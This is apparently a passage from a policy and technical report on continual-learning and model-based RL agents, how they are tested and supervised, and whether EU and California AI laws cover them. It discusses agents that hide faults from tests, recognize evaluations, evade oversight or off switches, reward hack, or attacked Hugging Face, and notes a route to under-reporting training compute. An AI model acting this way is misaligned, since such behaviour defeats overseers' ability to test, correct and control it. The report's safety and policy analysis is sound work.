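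Retraining until an agent passes its tests could also favor agents that hide their faults. Suppose each round of training has a 50 percent chance of producing a sound agent, a 40 percent chance of producing an openly faulty one and a 10 percent chance of producing one that hides its fault. The agent that finally passes is sound with a probability of 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 percent. That is a large improvement on 50 percent, but the chance of a hidden fault has also risen, from 10 to 17 percent. If better planning allowed most faulty agents to hide their faults, so that 40 percent had hidden faults and only 10 percent had open ones, the chance of a hidden fault in the agent that passes would be 0.4 / 0.9, or 44 percent.

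Byrnes thinks that if some agents tried to hide their faults and failed, developers would train these warning signs away, congratulate themselves and carry on. The Anthropic experiment on reward hacking gives this view some support, since standard RLHF made the model behave well in conversation but left much of its misbehavior when it acted as an agent. But OpenAI let outside investigators examine the attack on Hugging Face, so developers don't always quietly patch a problem and move on. Byrnes's prediction that the change from useful to dangerous would be rather sharp concerns agents that don't exist yet, and he offers no way to measure how close that change is.

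### Testing an agent that keeps learning

A test result applies to the weights the developers tested. If the weights stay fixed, the result remains informative as long as the agent meets situations like those in the test. If the agent keeps learning after the test, people are using a later version than the one the developers tested.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that an agent able to make scientific progress by itself would change a lot as it ran. Like human scientists, it would come up with ideas, keep the ones that work and build on them. It would therefore think of new actions and new ways of understanding its surroundings that its developers never had a chance to test. Even if its intentions were good at first, he writes, it "becomes a different AGI as you run it".

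Small risks can also add up. Suppose each week of learning has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance of at least one after a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%

Retesting the agent every month would catch some of these faults, although an agent that had learned to recognize tests might pass anyway. Monthly testing would also be expensive, because if 1,000 customers each have an agent that learns from their business, the developer soon has 1,000 different agents to test. Restoring the original weights would remove a fault, but also everything useful the agent had learned since.

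An LLM agent's behavior can change too, even if its weights are fixed, because it reads its own notes. A test with an empty memory may not predict how the agent behaves after six months of work. But its developers can copy the notes into a test, read them and delete a harmful entry, which is much harder to do with something an agent has learned in its weights.

### Supervision by a weaker AI

People can't review everything that thousands of agents do, so many researchers hope to have trusted AIs supervise more capable ones. A weaker AI might take longer to judge a decision, but it would need to check only a sample. Byrnes thinks continual learning undermines this plan. He imagines an agent that has spent six months working out the strategy and organization of a new company. Each decision depends on what the agent has learned about the market, the staff and its own earlier choices, so a supervisor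 that looks at one decision on its own can't tell whether it is good.

Suppose the agent has made 10,000 decisions and the supervisor checks 10 at random, or 0.1 percent. On average, the last decision checked comes about 91 percent of the way through the project. If the supervisor has to learn everything the agent knew at that point, it has to reconstruct that much of the project to check 0.1 percent of the decisions.

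Byrnes also argues that developers need a trustworthy supervisor to begin with. He regards LLMs as reasonably trustworthy but not competent enough to make much difference to the agents he expects. He adds that a supervisor that learned enough to follow the agent's new ideas might change in the same way as the agent.

The first of these objections may weaken as LLMs improve. Some checks also need little background knowledge. A supervisor doesn't have to understand a company's strategy to notice that an agent has sent money to an unknown account or rented servers without permission. Developers could also require the agent to write down its reasons, but they would then have to check that the record was faithful. These measures would catch clear rule violations more often than subtle ones, such as a business plan that depends on misleading customers.

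### Errors that continual learning removes

Continual learning also makes some failures less likely. Take the agent that collected more keys than it needed. Suppose it values an extra key at 1 when the true value is 0, and each experience moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards the truth. After ten useless keys, the value is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

An agent with fixed weights would go on collecting keys indefinitely, but the reward corrects a continually learning agent's value function as soon as the agent does something new. Byrnes therefore thinks LLM researchers worry too much about how a continually learning agent would generalize.

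He makes exceptions for irreversible plans and for experiences that an agent avoids because they would change its values, as people avoid addictive drugs. The correction also brings the agent's values closer to the reward function, which may itself be wrong. A fitness agent might discover in its second month of use that it can earn reward by shaking the step tracker.

Silver and Sutton see adaptation mainly as a safety benefit. A fixed system can become unsuited to its surroundings, for example when a pandemic changes how people live. An agent that keeps learning could adjust, and it could also detect that its behavior was causing concern or distress and change it. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that such a system might be safer than today's because it is more adaptive.

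An agent that wants people to be well can use their distress to find its mistakes, but an agent that gets reward when people show fewer signs of distress can also earn it by suppressing the signs, as Byrnes points out. Silver and Sutton expect an adaptive agent to learn to "circumvent malfunctioning hardware". For an agent that values only its task, an off switch that keeps interrupting its work is a similar obstacle.

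Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents working independently for long periods would give people fewer opportunities to intervene. But they suggest that the time it takes to get results in the real world might limit how fast such agents could improve. For example, a drug trial takes a long time even if an AI designed the drug, and an agent must wait for the result before it can learn from it.

This brake would be strong in medicine and much weaker in software, where an agent can run an experiment in seconds and thousands of copies can share what they learn. World models weaken it further, since Dreamer agents train mostly on imagined experience. An agent would still need real results to find its model's errors, so the brake might give people the most time in fields where mistakes are hardest to simulate.

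### Continual learning in late 2026

Most LLM agents in use in late 2026 have fixed weights. Developers change the weights between versions, when they can test the new model before releasing it. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that AI systems typically carried little or no information from one task to the next, but that no longer accurately describes agents that keep notes. They also count adapting to feedback within the context as reinforcement learning, so by their definition LLM agents already do some of what Silver and Sutton predict.

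Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence want to build agents that learn continually, but they have not yet shown one that does general-purpose work. For now, people can test an LLM agent in a way that they could not test the agents these companies propose, because the LLM agent's weights are fixed. This advantage would disappear if an LLM developer let its agents update their weights while working for customers. A model-based agent could have it too if its weights stayed fixed, as MuZero's do after training, but it would not then be the lifelong learner that Silver and Sutton want to build.

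## Whether current laws and safety tests would cover model-based agents

The European Union and California both regulate developers of the most capable AI models. Whether their laws would apply to a model-based RL agent depends on how they define those models. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train such an agent by reward in thousands of simulated factories, warehouses and laboratories. The agent has learned from almost no human text. It controls robots through motor commands and never produces language, but it can do a wide range of physical jobs.

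### The EU's definition and its shortcut

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and be usable in a variety of other systems. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data, but only as one possible training method, so training by reward doesn't by itself exclude a model-based agent. The European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

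Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler criterion. It has two parts:

- The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train the model.
- The model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The agent exceeds the compute figure by a factor of 2,000 but does not meet the second part. The Commission chose these outputs mainly because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which the Commission thinks gives them a wider range of abilities than any other type of output. It counts computer code as text, so an agent that typed commands into a terminal would probably meet the second part.

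The criterion is only indicative, and the Commission allows exceptions. A model trained only to transcribe speech meets the criterion but is too narrow to be general-purpose, while a model that doesn't meet it still counts if, "exceptionally", it is general and competent at a wide range of tasks. The Commission's examples of excluded models include one trained only to play chess or video games, which describes MuZero well, and one trained only to model weather or physical systems. Both lack the listed outputs and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The simulation-trained agent also lacks those outputs but isn't narrow, so the Act probably covers it.

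This conclusion takes some judgement, and the company makes the first assessment. If it looked only at the criterion, it would decide that the rules didn't cover the agent. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The definition also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, so it wouldn't cover an agent that never left the company's research program.

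If the agent is a general-purpose model, the company has stricter duties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and this agent was trained with 20 times that amount. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. It would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

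The rules for counting compute fit LLMs better than planners. Developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard, so the imagined experience of an agent like Dreamer would probably count. They may leave out the compute used to train "auxiliary" models such as value functions. This makes sense for an LLM, because its developers discard the value network after training, but a planner needs its value function to choose actions. Suppose a developer used 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a world model and policy, and 0.4 × 10²⁵ to train a separate value network. The total is above the threshold, but the developer could report a figure below it by calling the value network auxiliary. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

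The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its development and use, so the duty to assess systemic risk continues while an agent learns. Providers must track total compute over the model's whole life, but the Act's recital on compute mentions only work done before deployment. It is therefore unclear whether learning after deployment counts toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If it does, an agent that started with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used another 10²³ each month to learn would reach the threshold after 20 months.

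A robot can also fall under EU machinery law, whatever kind of AI controls it. The July amendments require the Commission to add safety requirements by August 2028 for AI systems that are machines or serve as safety components of machines. These requirements could apply to a model-based agent in a factory even if it is not a general-purpose model.

### California's definition

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

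None of these conditions requires language. The agent used twice the required compute and is clearly adaptable. Its motor commands can serve many purposes, as an LLM's tokens can, although a lawyer might argue that an agent that produces only motor commands lacks generality of output.

The data condition is a better argument for leaving the agent out. An LLM developer collects text before training begins, whereas this agent generated its own experience by acting in simulators. The agent might not meet the condition if "data set" means a collection that exists before training. But the term could also include the recorded experience used in training, and thousands of varied simulations would make that data set broad. The second reading seems more natural, so SB 53 probably covers the agent, although no court has settled the point.

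| Rule | Game-playing agent like MuZero | Simulation-trained general agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU criterion | Left out | Left out |
| EU definition | Left out | Probably covered once it is on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Left out | Probably covered, if simulated experience counts as a broad data set |

Even if SB 53 covers the agent, its developer might avoid the strictest duties, because these apply only to "large" frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A startup could raise a billion dollars, spend it on training and still have no revenue. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need additional legislation. The law also provides for yearly recommendations on updating its definitions.

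Both laws rely on training compute, which can be a poor guide to what a planner can do. MuZero became stronger at Go when it had more time to search, with no further training. In *Position* (2025), Osogami of IBM Research argues that training compute is a poor proxy for the risk of agents that do much of their computing during use. He proposes regulating agents by how autonomously they operate. Such rules would treat an LLM agent and a planner alike if both could work for a week without supervision.

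### A proposal to ban capable long-term planners

The EU requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models, which helps only if evaluations can reveal the danger. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues doubt that evaluations can reveal it in agents that plan far ahead.

The article concerns "long-term planning agents", meaning any algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when they expect it to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Michael Cohen told Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy in September 2024 that reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example. The simulation-trained agent would fit the definition if its rewards depended on results far in the future, regardless of whether it produced language or what data it had learned from.

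Cohen argues that to find out whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers would have to give it the chance. If the chance is real, the agent might succeed, but if it is fake, an agent that recognizes the test has a reason to behave well until its developers release it. Suppose 30 percent of candidate agents would escape if they could, and all of these recognize the test. Every candidate passes, and 30 percent of those that pass are still dangerous, so the developers have learned nothing from the test.

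Cohen adds that such tests could work well for years on agents that don't recognize them. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers showing that the tests work, but those results would not apply to the first agent that recognized the tests.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. To decide which agents are sufficiently capable, Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape human control, then estimating what resources and training could produce them. A compute limit could serve as a crude proxy. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the ban once scientists know how to make long-term planning agents safe.

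The ban would still allow some reinforcement learning. Cohen has proposed an agent that works with one person inside a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives during the current session. When the person presses a button to leave, the session ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. The design is inconvenient for business because the agent can't deal directly with customers or markets.

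Cohen accepts that the ban would also cover harmless agents. He says that some long-term planners might even be "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to tell which ones. He is not optimistic about drawing a tight boundary, and he concedes that the proposal may not be politically feasible yet. In the meantime, he suggests more transparency about companies' safety tests and export controls on hardware.

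The boundary has become harder to draw since 2024. Cohen called LLMs trained with RLHF an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but not very strong ones. Developers now also use RLVR, so the exemption for pure imitators would not cover the leading LLM agents. The ban might cover them, depending on whether training an LLM to finish long tasks counts as designing it to plan. The words "designed to" might also exclude networks like the Sokoban player, which learned to plan without being given a planner.

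Cohen says many academics dismiss the risk as speculation without finding a fault in the argument. Turner's view that trained agents may not pursue reward challenges Cohen's claim that advanced reinforcement learners would remove any threat to their reward. But the testing dilemma doesn't depend on that claim, since an agent with any long-term goal could have a reason to pass a test.

A stronger reply is that developers could also inspect an agent's internal plans or prove limits on what it can do, though neither method yet works for a general-purpose agent. An agent that recognizes a test may also still misbehave. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a scorer would judge them, and they misbehaved openly. Tests are therefore still worth running on today's agents, but passing them would be weak evidence of safety for an agent that could plan around its testers.

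### Which safety tests carry over

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks on its own. These thresholds describe what a system can do, so they apply equally well to a planner. Many of the methods for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold depend on language:

| Practice | Would it work for an agent without language? | What a developer would need |
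|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | New tasks to measure the capabilities |
| Isolated computers, limited permissions and off switches | Yes | Tests of whether the agent works around them |
| Written questions about dangerous knowledge | No | Simulated tasks that require the knowledge |
| Counting refusals of harmful requests | No | Goals that the agent can reach only by causing harm |
| Searching for prompts that bypass safeguards | No | A search for situations that cause unsafe actions |
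| Reading the chain of thought | No | Records of candidate plans, and tools to interpret latent states |

A researcher can write hundreds of harmful requests in a day to test whether an LLM refuses them. For a robot that receives its goals as pictures, a comparable test might give it a picture of an empty room as its goal while someone is asleep on the floor. The robot should leave the person alone, even though moving them would make the room look more like the picture. Each test needs a scene that the agent can act in, so a large collection would take far more work to build.

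A developer would also have to test the world model. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that approaches an obstacle hidden from view. Its internal state loses track of the obstacle, the world model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. A test that averaged the model's accuracy over ordinary scenes could miss this failure. The developer would need to check whether the internal state keeps track of hazards, whether predictions are accurate for the plans the planner selects, and how the whole system then behaves.

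Testing in simulation is more reliable if the simulator is independent of the one used in training. Suppose two simulators each leave out 5 percent of real hazards. If their omissions are independent, an agent trained in one and tested in the other misses only 0.25 percent of hazards in both training and testing. If the developer uses the same simulator for both, that figure is 5 percent. Wang and colleagues also note that the value of a simulated evaluation depends on its independence from the system it evaluates.

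The new companies' best-known safety statements don't include any such tests. AMI Labs has promised "controllable and safe" AI, and Silver has spoken about the research still needed, but neither statement commits a company to a capability threshold or a condition for stopping development. Coverage of Oak Lab's launch dealt with the company's technical aims.

SB 53 would require a large frontier developer to publish a written safety framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but a startup without revenue does not count as a large developer. The AI Act has no such revenue threshold for models that pose systemic risk, and it applies to companies outside the EU that sell there. Ineffable, which is based in London, would therefore have to assess and reduce those risks if it offered a covered agent to EU customers.
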